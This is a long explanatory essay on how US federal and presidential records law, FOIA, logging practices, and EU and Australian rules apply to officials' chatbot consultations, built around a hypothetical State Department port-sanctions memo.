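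In 2014, Congress required officials who use personal messaging accounts for government business to copy the messages to an official account within 20 days. But it wrote that rule for communication between individuals, so the rule doesn't clearly cover an official who consults a chatbot on a personal phone.

Commercial AI software is probably not a record unless the agency or its contractor has significantly modified it. *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, in Government Executive, reported that this exclusion covers "uses" of programs such as ChatGPT, but the Archives applies it only to the software, so a memo that ChatGPT drafted can still be a record. Because of the exclusion, an agency has no general duty under the Act to keep a working copy of a commercial model, which an investigator would need to rerun the officer's prompt.

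Even when material counts as a record, an agency may not have to keep it for long. General Records Schedule 5.2 lets agencies destroy transitory records, which they need for less than 180 days, as soon as they no longer need them. It also lets them destroy intermediary records, which are used to create later records, once the later record exists. The Archives says each category will cover some AI material. Otherwise the schedule for the finished product applies, and the Archives calls the use of AI "secondary". An email that a model drafted, for example, follows the schedule for emails.

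Schedule 5.2 excludes from both categories any record that an agency needs to start, sustain or evaluate a decision, or to provide evidence of how it was made. The Archives omits this condition from the short summary in its AI guidance, so an official who read only that guidance could easily conclude that every prompt behind a finished memo is disposable.

### Applying the rules to the port memo

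The table assumes that the desk officer used StateChat, the State Department's internal chatbot, and that the system saved the exchange. The classifications apply the Archives' guidance to an invented case, so a department lawyer could reasonably disagree with some of them.

| Item | Probably a federal record? | When the department could destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| The 14 cables | Yes, but the copies in the prompt are probably extras | The originals when their schedule allows, the extra copies at any time |
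| The prompt | Yes, because the officer used it for official work | Possibly once the memo exists, unless it is evidence of the decision |
| The model's answer | Yes, for the same reason | As for the prompt |
| The chain of thought | Unclear | As for the answer, if the department received it |
| The officer's edited drafts | Only if the officer circulated them and they add something | At any time, if they aren't records |
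| The final memo | Yes | When its schedule allows, which may be never |
| The system's audit trail | Probably not, until someone uses it officially | At any time before then, unless another legal duty applies |

The final memo is the easiest item to decide to keep, because the officer wrote it as part of the job and circulated it, and the assistant secretary relied on it. The department would also keep the cables whether or not anyone pasted them into a chatbot. But the cable archive doesn't show which 14 the officer chose. If the memo doesn't list them, the prompt may be the only evidence of that choice.

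The Archives' examples of likely records include prompts that an employee saves in an agency system and uses for official purposes "other than personal convenience". A prompt asking for a sanctions recommendation fits that description. The department could still call it an intermediary record, since the officer used it to produce the memo, and delete it on the day the memo was finished. The best reply is that Schedule 5.2 doesn't treat a record as intermediary if it is needed as evidence of decision-making. The prompt is such evidence because it contains the line about the assistant secretary's preference, which might explain the recommendation and might appear nowhere else.

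The same argument applies to the model's answer, because without that answer nobody could tell whether the officer had strengthened the advice. Intermediate drafts may not have to be kept, because federal regulations treat a working draft as a record only if its author circulated it for an official purpose and it contains unique information that helps explain how the agency formed its policy. A draft that the officer showed to nobody would not qualify, even if it contained the crucial edit.

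The Archives doesn't mention the chain of thought. If StateChat displayed it and saved it with the answer, it would be sensible to treat the two as one output. If the vendor withheld the full text, the department has arguably never received it and can't preserve it. An officer might also receive the chain of thought and never open it. It would then resemble the unused query results that the Archives regards as non-records, even though the adopted answer may have depended on it.

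Deleting the prompt would lose much less information if the final memo disclosed the officer's sources, instructions to the model and policy reasons. Investigators would still have to trust the officer's description and could not rerun the exact prompt, but the department could claim much more credibly that it had documented the decision adequately.

### Whether agencies should keep more

Keeping every AI exchange would produce an enormous archive. An official put the number of AI users across the government at more than 3.4 million in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. If each user entered ten prompts per working day, they would produce more than 34 million prompts a day. Within nine working days, that would exceed the about 300 million emails the National Archives received from the Obama administration (Foster, Zelinsky and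 Armstrong, 2026, *Brief for Former Senior National Security Officials as Amici Curiae*).

Storing this much text would be fairly cheap, but reviewing it would not, because someone has to search it and remove classified or private information before releasing any of it. Most of it would also be useless to an inquiry. Requests to shorten an email or explain an acronym, for example, do not need to be kept permanently.

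Another reason to limit what departments keep is to protect candour. Officials need to try out bad ideas, and they may ask fewer half-formed questions if they expect an inspector to read every one. They may also switch to a commercial tool on a personal phone, which leaves the department with no copy. Agencies have long let staff discard rough notes for much the same reason, and an officer who uses a chatbot as a notepad can fairly ask why the rule should be stricter.

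This comparison with a notepad works for brainstorming but not for a recommendation that the officer takes from the model. If an officer throws away rough notes, an investigator can still ask what was in them and how the argument developed. The answer may be self-serving, but the officer remembers some of it. If the model supplied the argument, the officer can recall only the exchange, and the model has no memory of producing the answer. The written exchange is then most of the evidence of how the advice took shape, so losing it does more damage than losing a human adviser's notes.

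In the port case, keeping prompts could make the officer less candid with the model, but this would probably improve the advice. If the officer knew that the department would keep the prompt, they might leave out the line about which way the assistant secretary leans. The model would then be less likely to slant its answer.

Another weakness of the selective approach is that people classify the material before they know whether it will matter. Officers will in good faith delete prompts they think are trivial, and they have a motive to call a prompt trivial if they suspect that it looks bad. The time limits add to the problem, because if a policy fails after six months, the 180 days for a transitory record run out at about the same time.

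Agencies could avoid much of this without keeping everything. The Archives suggests that an agency might require staff who use AI to search for documents under the Freedom of Information Act to save their prompts in each case file, because the agency may have to explain the search in a sworn declaration. The State Department could similarly file the prompt and answer with any decision memo that relied on a model for its recommendation or reasons. This wouldn't need a new statute, because the Archives already tells agencies to treat AI material as a record if they decide they need it for legal or business purposes. The rule would cover a tiny fraction of the department's AI use, and officers could still discard their summaries and abandoned questions.

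### What the courts decided about printed e-mail

The closest precedent is a lawsuit over e-mail. In January 1989, as the Reagan administration was leaving office, the journalist Scott Armstrong, a research group called the National Security Archive and others sued to stop the White House from erasing its e-mail backups. Investigators had used messages from such backups to help reconstruct the Iran-Contra affair, a secret arms deal.

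In *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1993), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that the electronic versions of e-mails remained records after staff printed them, because the printouts left out significant information. The government said that staff had instructions to print and file any e-mail that qualified as a record, and argued that the electronic version was then only an extra copy. But the printouts often omitted who had sent a message, who had received it and when. For example, a message might identify people only by user names, or go to a distribution list whose members did not appear on the page. The judges called the printouts "dismembered documents" and compared them to memos with the "to" and "from" lines cut off.

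A model's answer without its prompt is incomplete in much the same way as the printouts in the e-mail case, from which a reader could not tell who knew what, and when. "The department should sanction the operator" means something different if the officer asked the model to assess the options than if the officer asked for the strongest case for sanctions. The answer alone doesn't show what the officer asked, which cables the model received, or that the officer mentioned the assistant secretary.

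The comparison doesn't settle the legal question. The messages in *Armstrong* qualified as records, and the court had to decide whether paper copies could replace them. A department could argue that the ruling doesn't apply to a prompt because it is a separate document and was never a record. The court also didn't require the White House to save every message. In *Public Citizen v. Carlin* (1999), the D.C. Circuit later upheld a schedule that let agencies delete electronic originals after copying them properly into a recordkeeping system. Together, the two cases support the modest rule that an agency required to keep a model's answer should also keep the information that gives it meaning, in any convenient format.

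Outsiders would have difficulty enforcing even that. In an earlier ruling in the *Armstrong* case, in 1991, the D.C. Circuit held that private groups can challenge an agency's recordkeeping guidelines in court but can't sue directly to stop an official from destroying a record in violation of them. Congress left that enforcement to agency heads, the attorney general, and the Archivist of the United States, who runs the National Archives. A historian could therefore challenge a State Department policy that let officers delete all prompts. But if the policy was adequate and one officer ignored it, the historian could at most press those responsible for enforcement to act.

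### Why National Security Council papers follow a different law

If the port memo's author had worked for the National Security Council, the rules for federal agencies would not have applied. The council coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, and its staff regularly turn advice from departments such as State into options for him. When *Armstrong* returned to the D.C. Circuit in 1996, a divided court held that the council isn't an agency under the Federal Records Act. The judges considered how closely it worked with the president, how much authority he had delegated to it and whether it had its own structure. It had an organised staff, but that staff worked closely with the president and had no substantial authority apart from him. The council had treated some of its papers as agency records for years, but the court did not think this made it an agency.

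The council's papers therefore come under the Presidential Records Act of 1978. If the State Department sends its port memo to the council, the department's copy is a federal record and the council's copy is a presidential one. If a council staffer asks a model for options on the port, the resulting material comes under the 1978 Act alone. The National Archives limited its August guidance to the Federal Records Act, so the guidance does not cover this material.

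The 1978 Act grew out of a dispute over Richard Nixon's tapes and papers. Presidents had traditionally owned their papers, and after resigning in 1974 Nixon made an agreement that would have allowed the eventual destruction of his Oval Office recordings. Congress responded by passing a law that gave the government control of the material, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977). The 1978 Act then set a permanent rule for later presidents. *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the government owns the records that presidents and their staff create in their official duties, while private papers remain personal.

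The president must ensure that presidential records adequately document his official "activities, deliberations, decisions, and policies". The inclusion of "deliberations" is a good reason to keep a prompt that shaped advice to him. He controls the records while in office but can destroy them only in narrow circumstances, and the Archivist takes custody when he leaves. The public has to wait at least five years for access.

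Those records are useful to the next administration because, as Foster and colleagues point out, the council's files sometimes contain the only account of what a former president and a foreign leader told each other. KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* reports that John Bellinger, a legal adviser to the council under George W. Bush, said he and his colleagues sometimes requested Clinton-era papers to find out what had been said.

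### The 2026 dispute over the Presidential Records Act

On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch customarily treats as binding, issued *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026). The opinion concluded that the whole Act was invalid and that the president "need not further comply". In a complaint filed that month, the Freedom of the Press Foundation (2026) alleged that President Trump and his lawyers had already reached this conclusion and requested an opinion to support it.

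The White House issued its own records guidance in April. Lucas (2026) reported in *Trump White House to Preserve Records Despite DOJ Opinion* that a spokeswoman promised "a rigorous records retention program". That would have made retention a choice rather than an obligation. Foretek (2026) reported in *Judge Challenges DOJ On Trump Records Act Defiance* that a government lawyer at a hearing on 13 May couldn't say whether the White House would follow the Act's requirements before disposing of records.

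After historians and watchdog groups sued, Judge John Bates granted a preliminary injunction on 20 May. He found that the White House guidance probably did not comply with the Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026). Law&Crime reports that he saw a substantial risk of non-compliance for electronic records on personal devices, records that the president or vice president creates, and records that the president discards.

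The injunction took effect on 26 May. Bates ordered the National Security Council, the White House Office, the vice president's office and several other bodies to comply with the Act and not to rely on the Justice Department's opinion or the new guidance. He also named officials, including the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the homeland security adviser, Stephen Miller. The order doesn't bind Trump or Vice President JD Vance themselves. Bates gave no relief against the National Archives or the Justice Department, because the groups might lack the legal right to sue them.

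For now, a council staffer who consults a model about a port has to follow the 1978 Act. If the president typed the question himself, the injunction would not directly require him to save it, but his staff would still have to comply with the Act for material that reached them.

#### The constitutional arguments

The Justice Department starts from the rule that Congress can pass a law only if the Constitution gives it the power. For most of the country's history, presidents owned their papers and Congress left them alone, which the department takes as a "telling indication" that Congress has no such power. It rejects several possible sources of that power. Congress can seek information for its own work, but the department sees no valid legislative need for a permanent rule about every presidential record. It says that Congress's power over agencies doesn't extend to the presidency and that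 Congress can't use its control of spending to regulate another branch. The Constitution's Necessary and Proper Clause allows laws that help the government use its powers, but the department says this Act restricts the president.

The department also argues that the Act shifts power from the president to Congress. It relies heavily on *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), in which the Supreme Court restricted congressional demands for a president's personal financial records. It says the 1977 *Nixon* ruling concerned one president's papers in extraordinary circumstances, and also that the Court decided it wrongly. The administration adds that keeping records takes staff time and could discourage frank advice.

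Bates thought the Act was probably constitutional on two grounds. The Property Clause lets Congress make rules for property that belongs to the United States, and he held that Congress can designate future presidential records as such property. He also thought the Act fell within the Necessary and Proper Clause because it makes the executive branch more accountable and efficient. Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional* notes that the department's opinion never mentions the Property Clause. The omission is serious because the same office told Congress in 1978 that work government employees produce in the course of their duties is government property.

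Much depends on who owns a record when it is created. If the president owns it, Congress can't use the Property Clause to regulate it. The D.C. Circuit found that Nixon had owned his papers when Congress took them, and the government paid his estate $18 million in 2000. But those papers existed before Congress changed the rule, whereas every president since 1981 has taken office knowing that the government would own his official records. The claim to private ownership is weakest for papers that the president didn't write. The White House bodies covered by the Act had at least 840 employees in September 2025, according to Foster and colleagues, and most rarely or never dealt with the president. There seems to be little reason to treat a prompt that one of them typed into a government chatbot as his personal property.

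The argument that Congress gains power is also weaker for preservation than for access. Congress has no right under the Act to see a sitting president's records. A committee can subpoena a former president's records if it needs them and can't get the information elsewhere, but both the former and the current president can still claim executive privilege. Even if a court struck down the provision on committee access, the duty to preserve could probably survive, because Congress included a clause to keep the rest of the Act in force if one part fell.

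Some conservatives take a position between the two sides. Michael Edney, a lawyer who worked for the council under Bush, told NPR that Congress could probably pass a "thoughtful" preservation law. He objects to automatic access for Congress and to the presumption that the public will eventually see the records. Foster and colleagues report that the former officials they represent, who served presidents of both parties, did not find that the Act discouraged candid advice or created an undue burden. Those officials signed a brief for one side, but they worked under the Act. Former leaders of the National Archives also described the burden as minimal in their own *Brief of Amici Curiae by Former National Archives and Records Administration Officials* (2026).

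#### The appeal

The D.C. Circuit heard the administration's appeal on 16 October 2026. According to Raw Story's *Judge rips Trump DOJ lawyer to his face over ‘sad’ push* (2026), which relies on a New York Times report, the judges asked whether a president could sell his records or leave them to his heirs if he owned them. The government's lawyer said a former president would look after them better than a hostile successor would. Judge Cornelia Pillard called the fear of hostile successors "such a sad and such a partisan view".

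Judge Justin Walker, a Trump appointee, was more sympathetic to the government. He asked whether a foreign adversary could use AI to mine the stored records, and whether Congress could impose similar rules on the Supreme Court. Foreign spying is a real risk that would increase if the archive also held every prompt, but it is a better argument for stronger security than for letting a president own the files. Hallas (2026), in *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records*, also reported that the court forcefully questioned the ownership argument. The government could still win despite that questioning, and the case could still go to the Supreme Court.

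The D.C. Circuit had issued no reported ruling by early December 2026, so the injunction remained the main protection for the council's records. If the administration wins, Trump could decide which of the council's prompts, model outputs and memos to keep, and could take them with him when his term ends in January 2029.

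## Logging an AI consultation so it can be examined later

A department can keep only what its software recorded about an AI consultation. A chatbot usually saves a conversation so that the user can return to it. The saved copy may leave out the model's version, its standing instructions and the text of the documents it searched.

### What a log should contain

Suppose the port policy has failed, the desk officer has left the State Department, and an investigator who has never used StateChat has to reconstruct the advice. The log would need to contain these items:

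| Item | In the port case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The standing text that the department or vendor puts ahead of every prompt | What information the model had, and why it may have recommended sanctions |
| Prompt | The officer's exact words, including the line about the assistant secretary, and all earlier messages | The same |
| Retrieved documents | The 14 cables as the model received them, and any others the system found by itself | What the advice rested on, and whether the reasoning was sound |
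| Tool calls | The model's requests to other software, such as a search of a company register, and the results | The same |
| Model version and sampling settings | The version's full name, and how much randomness the software used | Whether a later rerun is a fair test of why the model recommended sanctions |
| Output | Every answer, including those the officer rejected | Who recommended what |
| Chain of thought | The full text or a summary, labelled as one or the other | Possible clues to why the model recommended sanctions |
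| Human edits | Each change between the model's answer and the final memo | Who recommended what |
| Times and users | Who wrote, opened, changed and approved each item, and when | Who recommended what, and whether the reasons came before the decision |

System instructions are easy to overlook because users normally can't see them. If the department had instructed the model to support the administration's stated priorities in every conversation, that instruction could have shaped the port advice as much as anything the officer typed.

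The log needs to include the text the model received from each retrieved document, not just a link, because search tools often pass the model only a few paragraphs of a long document. If the model received only the first page of a cable, and the embassy's doubts about the ownership reports were on the third, the investigator needs to know that the model didn't receive them.

Rejected answers matter because most chatbots let users ask for another attempt. The officer might have received four answers that favoured a formal warning before the fifth recommended sanctions. A log with only the fifth answer would hide this.

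The log has to name the exact model version. OpenAI's developer documentation lists dated releases such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23", and a label like "ChatGPT" could refer to dozens of them. *Transparency and explainability*, guidance from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, advises agencies to document the models they use, with their versions, creators and owners.

The department could save the model's answer with the final memo so that anyone can see what people changed. If several people worked on the memo, the investigator would also need the word processor's version history to see who made each change.

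### Why running the model again is no substitute

An investigator without a log might try asking the model the same question again. To do this properly, they would need the exact prompt and documents, and even then the new answer could differ from the original.

An operator can switch off randomness by making the model always take the most probable token, but on a vendor's servers, answers to the same prompt often still vary. Willison (2025), a programmer's blog, quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which attributes this to servers processing requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is.

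Batch size can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and the order affects rounding. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down both times. If it adds the two small numbers together first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds up to 101. The rounding errors in a language model are far smaller, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. The model then generates every later token from a different text.

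Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. Making the calculation independent of batch size gave identical outputs every time but required about 34% more processing. Morph sells a specialised model for editing code, so it has an interest in the problem. Eighty answers to a policy question could differ in wording and still all recommend sanctions, but in a close case, a small difference early in the text could lead to a different recommendation.

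The version that gave the advice may also have disappeared. OpenAI made GPT-4.5 available to developers in February 2025 and ended their access that July, so an inquiry that started six months after a memo could have been unable to test the model. Vendors sometimes close whole services, as OpenAI did with its interface for generating video in September 2026. An agency could negotiate continued access to old versions, or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and store a copy.

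A rerun can still be useful evidence. If the same model version recommends sanctions in 19 out of 20 runs, the investigator learns how it tends to answer that prompt, but only the log shows which answer the officer received.

### Raw and summarised chains of thought

Many vendors show users only a model-written summary of the chain of thought. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it withheld the raw text and cited competitive advantage among its reasons. It also wanted to monitor the raw text for signs of manipulation, and training the model to make that text presentable would have made monitoring less effective.

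A summary can leave out the passage an investigator most needs. The raw text might include a line noting that the assistant secretary wants sanctions, so the memo should open with the ownership reports. The summary might describe this as "weighing evidence about ownership", and a reader would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

The raw reasoning text may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer, and a summary of that text leaves out still more. A log should therefore indicate whether it contains the raw text or a summary. Some vendors also report how many tokens of reasoning the model generated, and the log should include that figure. If the model generated 6,000 tokens and the summary has 90 words, the investigator can estimate how much text the summary omits.

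A department that wants the raw text could run an open-weight model on its own computers and save everything the model generates. It could also ask the vendor to keep the raw text for an agreed period and release it only to an official inquiry, though the vendor might refuse or charge heavily.

### What vendors keep, and for how long

Vendors keep customers' data mainly to run their services and detect misuse. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it to, or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Some of its developer products store conversations until the customer deletes them.

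Organisations with sensitive material often want the vendor to keep less data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an option, which requires approval, under which the company doesn't keep a customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. This reduces the damage from a breach at the vendor, but if the department failed to save the exchange, an inquiry can't get it from the vendor.

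Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention policy for business customers of two advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It later announced a programme that would let customers with zero-retention policies keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. This arrangement is better for accountability than a 30-day copy at the vendor or no copy at all, provided the customer keeps the data long enough.

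OpenAI also sells organisations a way to collect their own logs. Its Compliance Platform logs activity in an organisation's ChatGPT workspace. OpenAI describes the log as "immutable" and "append-only", meaning that users can add entries but can't change them. The platform keeps the data for only 30 days, so an organisation that wants it for longer has to download the log continuously and store it.

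These are commercial terms, and a government contract can set different ones. But if the State Department bought a service on the standard terms and never downloaded the log, the record of the port consultation would have disappeared about five months before the policy failed.

### Making later changes visible

If the department stores its own log, an investigator has to trust whoever administers it. After a failure, an official might want to change the model's cautious answer from "consider sanctions if the ownership reports prove accurate" to "impose sanctions". That would make the model look responsible for the officer's stronger wording.

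A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns a text of any length into a short code, called a digest. The same text always gives the same digest, and almost any change gives a different one. In a hash chain, the software calculates each digest from the new entry together with the digest before it:

digest of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, digest of entry *n* − 1)

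In a toy version that can be checked by hand, the software turns the text of each entry into a number. To get a digest, it multiplies the previous digest by 7, adds the new entry's number and keeps the last three digits. For the first entry, the previous digest is zero.

| Entry | Number for its text | Original digest | Digest after someone alters entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The prompt | 412 | 412 | 412 |
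| 2. The 14 cables | 905 | 789 | 789 |
| 3. The model's answer | 268, altered to 519 | 791 | 042 |
| 4. The officer's memo | 733 | 270 | 027 |
| 5. The assistant secretary's approval | 150 | 040 | 339 |

For entry 3, the software calculates 7 × 789 + 268 = 5,791 and keeps 791. After the change, it calculates 7 × 789 + 519 = 6,042, so the digest becomes 042. Entry 4's digest depends on entry 3's, so it changes from 270 to 027 even though nobody touched the memo, and entry 5's digest changes as well. An investigator who repeats the calculation will find that the stored digests stop matching at entry 3.

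The toy version has only 1,000 possible digests, so a forger could easily find another text that gives 791. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose digests are so long that nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same digest.

A person who controls the whole log can still alter entry 3 and recalculate every digest after it. The department can guard against this by regularly sending the latest digest to someone outside that person's control. If the inspector general, who investigates misconduct in the department, received the digest 040 on the day of the approval, a rewritten log ending in 339 would not match it.

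The chain shows only that nobody has changed the entries since the software recorded them, not that the entries were true. If the officer had read only three of the 14 cables but typed that they had read them all, the chain would preserve the false statement.

It also doesn't prove that the log is complete. The officer might have worked out the argument with a commercial chatbot on a personal phone, then asked StateChat a tidy question whose answer they already knew. Removing a recorded entry breaks the chain, but an exchange that never entered the log leaves no gap. Automatic recording helps because the officer can't choose which StateChat exchanges to include. The department could also compare the number of entries with the number of requests on the vendor's bill, but neither measure would reveal the conversation on the phone.

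### Committing to a record without publishing it

A foreign ministry can't publish its prompts to prove that it hasn't altered them. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016; published in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review in 2017) proposes a way around this kind of problem for automated government decisions, such as choosing taxpayers for audit or granting visas.

"Accountable Algorithms" argues that publishing a program's code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Even an expert may be unable to predict from the code how the program will behave, and the code doesn't prove that the agency used that version in a particular case. Publication can also expose private information or show tax cheats how to avoid an audit. The paper therefore recommends that when agencies make a decision, they also create evidence that an overseer can check later.

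Their main tool for this is a cryptographic commitment. *How can Cryptographic Proofs Provide a Guarantee of Financial Solvency?*, published by the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, compares it to a sealed envelope. The agency calculates a digest from the secret document and a long random number, and publishes only the digest. It can later show the document and the number to an overseer, who repeats the calculation. If the result matches, the agency has produced the document it committed to. The random number prevents outsiders from confirming a guess about the contents. Without it, someone who suspected that a short entry read "impose sanctions" could calculate the digest of those words and compare it with the published one.

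Kroll and colleagues also use zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a tax agency could prove that it had applied the rule it committed to in advance, without disclosing the rule or anyone's tax return.

Later researchers adapted these methods to government secrecy. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a system in which judges, law enforcement agencies and companies publish commitments to secret surveillance actions and prove that their behaviour is consistent with those commitments. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a record-keeping system that prevents back-dating and lets the public audit secret records without reading them.

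The State Department could use the simpler half of this today. Each night it could publish one cryptographic commitment to its whole AI log, and a congressional committee that later obtained the port entries could check that they hadn't been changed since. The commitment would also make it harder to pass off a reason written afterward as an earlier one.

Zero-knowledge proofs would help less. They suit a rule that an agency can state in advance, but a language model has no separate rule for deciding when to recommend sanctions. With a lot of computation, a proof could establish that a particular version of the model produced a particular answer from a particular prompt, but not why it did. Commitments also don't force the department to disclose the log entries. If it refuses to hand them over, or has lost the random number, the committee needs some legal power over it.

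### What logging would cost

Suppose that 10,000 staff each consult a model 20 times a day on 250 working days a year, and that each consultation takes up 80 kilobytes. That is enough for about 13,000 words of plain text, so it could hold a prompt, an answer and a dozen short cables. The total is:

10,000 × 20 × 250 × 80 kilobytes = 4 billion kilobytes, or 4 terabytes a year

A single hard drive can hold that much. If all of StateChat's more than 62,000 users consulted it at this rate, they would produce about 25 terabytes a year, still a modest amount for a large organisation. Scanned documents, images, long chains of thought and backup copies would increase the figure.

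Protecting the log would cost much more. A foreign intelligence service that stole it could learn which options the department was considering, which reports it doubted and what its officials didn't understand. Finished memos reveal less of this, and the department normally keeps them in separate files with separate restrictions. A log that collects everything in one place needs encryption, key management, staff to monitor who opens it, and separate systems for classified material.

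The department can reduce the danger by logging each cable's reference number and digest instead of another full copy. An investigator can then fetch the cable from the existing archive and check that its digest matches. This works only if the log also identifies any passages the search tool selected, because the model may not have received the whole cable.

Review would also cost more than storage. The assumptions above give 50 million consultations a year, and reviewing each for one minute would occupy more than 400 people full time. No department would review them all, but a search for the port operator's name alone might return several thousand exchanges for someone with the right clearance to read. Software can sort the results, but people would still need to check its decisions about sensitive passages.

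### European and Australian rules

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

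Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Organisations that use the systems have the same duty under Article 26, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They will start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, law enforcement and migration, and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. The amending text from the Council of the EU (2026) gives older systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly before then.

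Even after those dates, a European version of the port memo would probably fall outside the rules. Foreign-policy advice isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, although a foreign ministry's tool for assessing visa applications could be. The Act also excludes AI systems that are "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. That would cover a model that a ministry used only for security advice, but perhaps not a general office chatbot. According to Verfassungsblog, national security, which the Act excludes, is likely to be hard to separate from public security.

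Australian guidance would cover the port memo more directly. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* treats all AI content that federal agencies create or receive as official records, but lets agencies destroy those of little value. The US National Archives, by contrast, first asks whether the material is a record. RIMPA (2025), an Australian body for records managers, reported an update to the Australian guidance in June 2025.

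Agencies should keep AI outputs that support decisions, contribute to significant documents or serve as the main evidence of a recommendation. The archives says agencies generally don't need to keep prompts, but that a high-value document may justify keeping the prompts and source material behind it. The Digital Transformation Agency also warns that prompts, inputs and raw outputs may be official records. Under this guidance, the department would almost certainly keep the model's port recommendation and would have a strong reason to keep the prompt.

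The European rules set a minimum period for keeping records but protect little of what matters in policy advice. The Australian guidance protects more, but relies on each agency to judge correctly which documents are important. It also notes that chatbots are generally poor places to keep records, and advises agencies to move important outputs into a proper records system with the details that give them context.

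The National Archives of Australia suggests that an agency consider whether to use AI for a task if it decides it needs the prompts as evidence but has no way to keep them. An officer whose only chatbot saves nothing could still use it to shorten an email, but should write a sanctions recommendation without it.

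## Who may read the record

A log of the port consultation contributes to accountability only once it reaches someone other than the officials who approved the advice. In the United States, anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966. Inspectors general and congressional committees can demand more, including classified material, but they first have to know that the material exists.

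### What counts as an agency record

FOIA gives the public a right to "agency records" unless one of nine exemptions applies. Congress never defined the term, so the courts did. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), a publisher had asked the Justice Department for copies of tax rulings that the department had received from district courts. The department said these weren't its records, but the Court disagreed. It held that material is an agency record if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. Control means that the material came into the agency's possession in the legitimate conduct of its duties. In a dispute, the agency must prove that the material fails this test.

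Under this test, a prompt that the State Department has not yet deleted is open to a request, even if the department could lawfully delete it. How the test applies to the port consultation depends on where the officer held the conversation.

#### On an agency system

If the officer used StateChat, the department created the prompt and obtained the answer, so the dispute would be about whether the department controlled them. The closest precedent is the D.C. Circuit's *Cause of Action Institute v. Office of Management and Budget* (2021), in which a transparency group sought the web-browsing histories of four senior officials. The court considered whether the agencies meant to keep control of the histories, whether the agencies could use and dispose of them, whether staff had relied on them, and whether the histories were part of the agencies' filing systems. The agencies had generally let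 staff delete their histories and had never used them. The court therefore held that the histories were not agency records, even though they were stored on government computers.

The port conversation is more likely than a browsing history to count as an agency record. A browser compiles its history automatically, and people mostly use it to find a page again, whereas the officer wrote the prompt to get advice and put the answer into a memo. An article in the National Law Review draws a similar distinction and adds that usage logs, retention rules and the ability to export conversations would all suggest agency control. Because the D.C. Circuit gave weight to use by people other than the author, the department might reply that only the officer read the prompt. That reply is weak if the court treats the prompt and answer as one exchange, because the assistant secretary relied on the answer.

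In the browser ruling, the judges considered how much control the agencies had actually exercised, not how much they could have. That test creates an awkward incentive, because a department that lets officers delete their chats and never looks at them has a better argument for secrecy than one that keeps a careful log.

#### On a personal account

An officer can't keep a work conversation from being read just by holding it on a personal account. In *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2016), John Holdren, the head of a White House science office, had used an email account at a private research centre for some of his work, and the office refused to search it. The D.C. Circuit compared this to an agency head leaving paper files at his daughter's house and claiming that she controlled them. The court sent the case back without deciding whether any of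 the emails were agency records.

In practice, somebody has to know that the account exists. The group that sued learned of Holdren's address from a document in an earlier lawsuit. An email also leaves a copy with its recipient, who may work for the government, but a chatbot conversation on a personal phone has no recipient who might reveal it.

An officer could also refuse to hand the conversation over. In a separate opinion, Judge Sri Srinivasan wrote that an agency isn't "withholding" a document if an official keeps it under a claim that it is personal property. He relied on a 1980 Supreme Court case about Henry Kissinger's notes of his telephone calls as secretary of state. Kissinger had given the notes to the Library of Congress after the department's legal adviser called them personal papers. The department could discipline an officer who wrongly made such a claim, but a FOIA requester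 might still not get the conversation.

#### On a vendor's server

A requester may be unable to get a record if the only surviving copy belongs to the company that runs the model. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a group of doctors sought the raw data behind a study linking a diabetes drug to deaths from heart disease. The government had paid about $15 million for the study and had a right to take custody of the data, and regulators had relied on the published results. But the agency that funded the study had never obtained the data, so the U.S. Supreme Court held that they were not agency records. By the same reasoning, a department's contractual right to download its chats wouldn't help a requester if the department had never used it.

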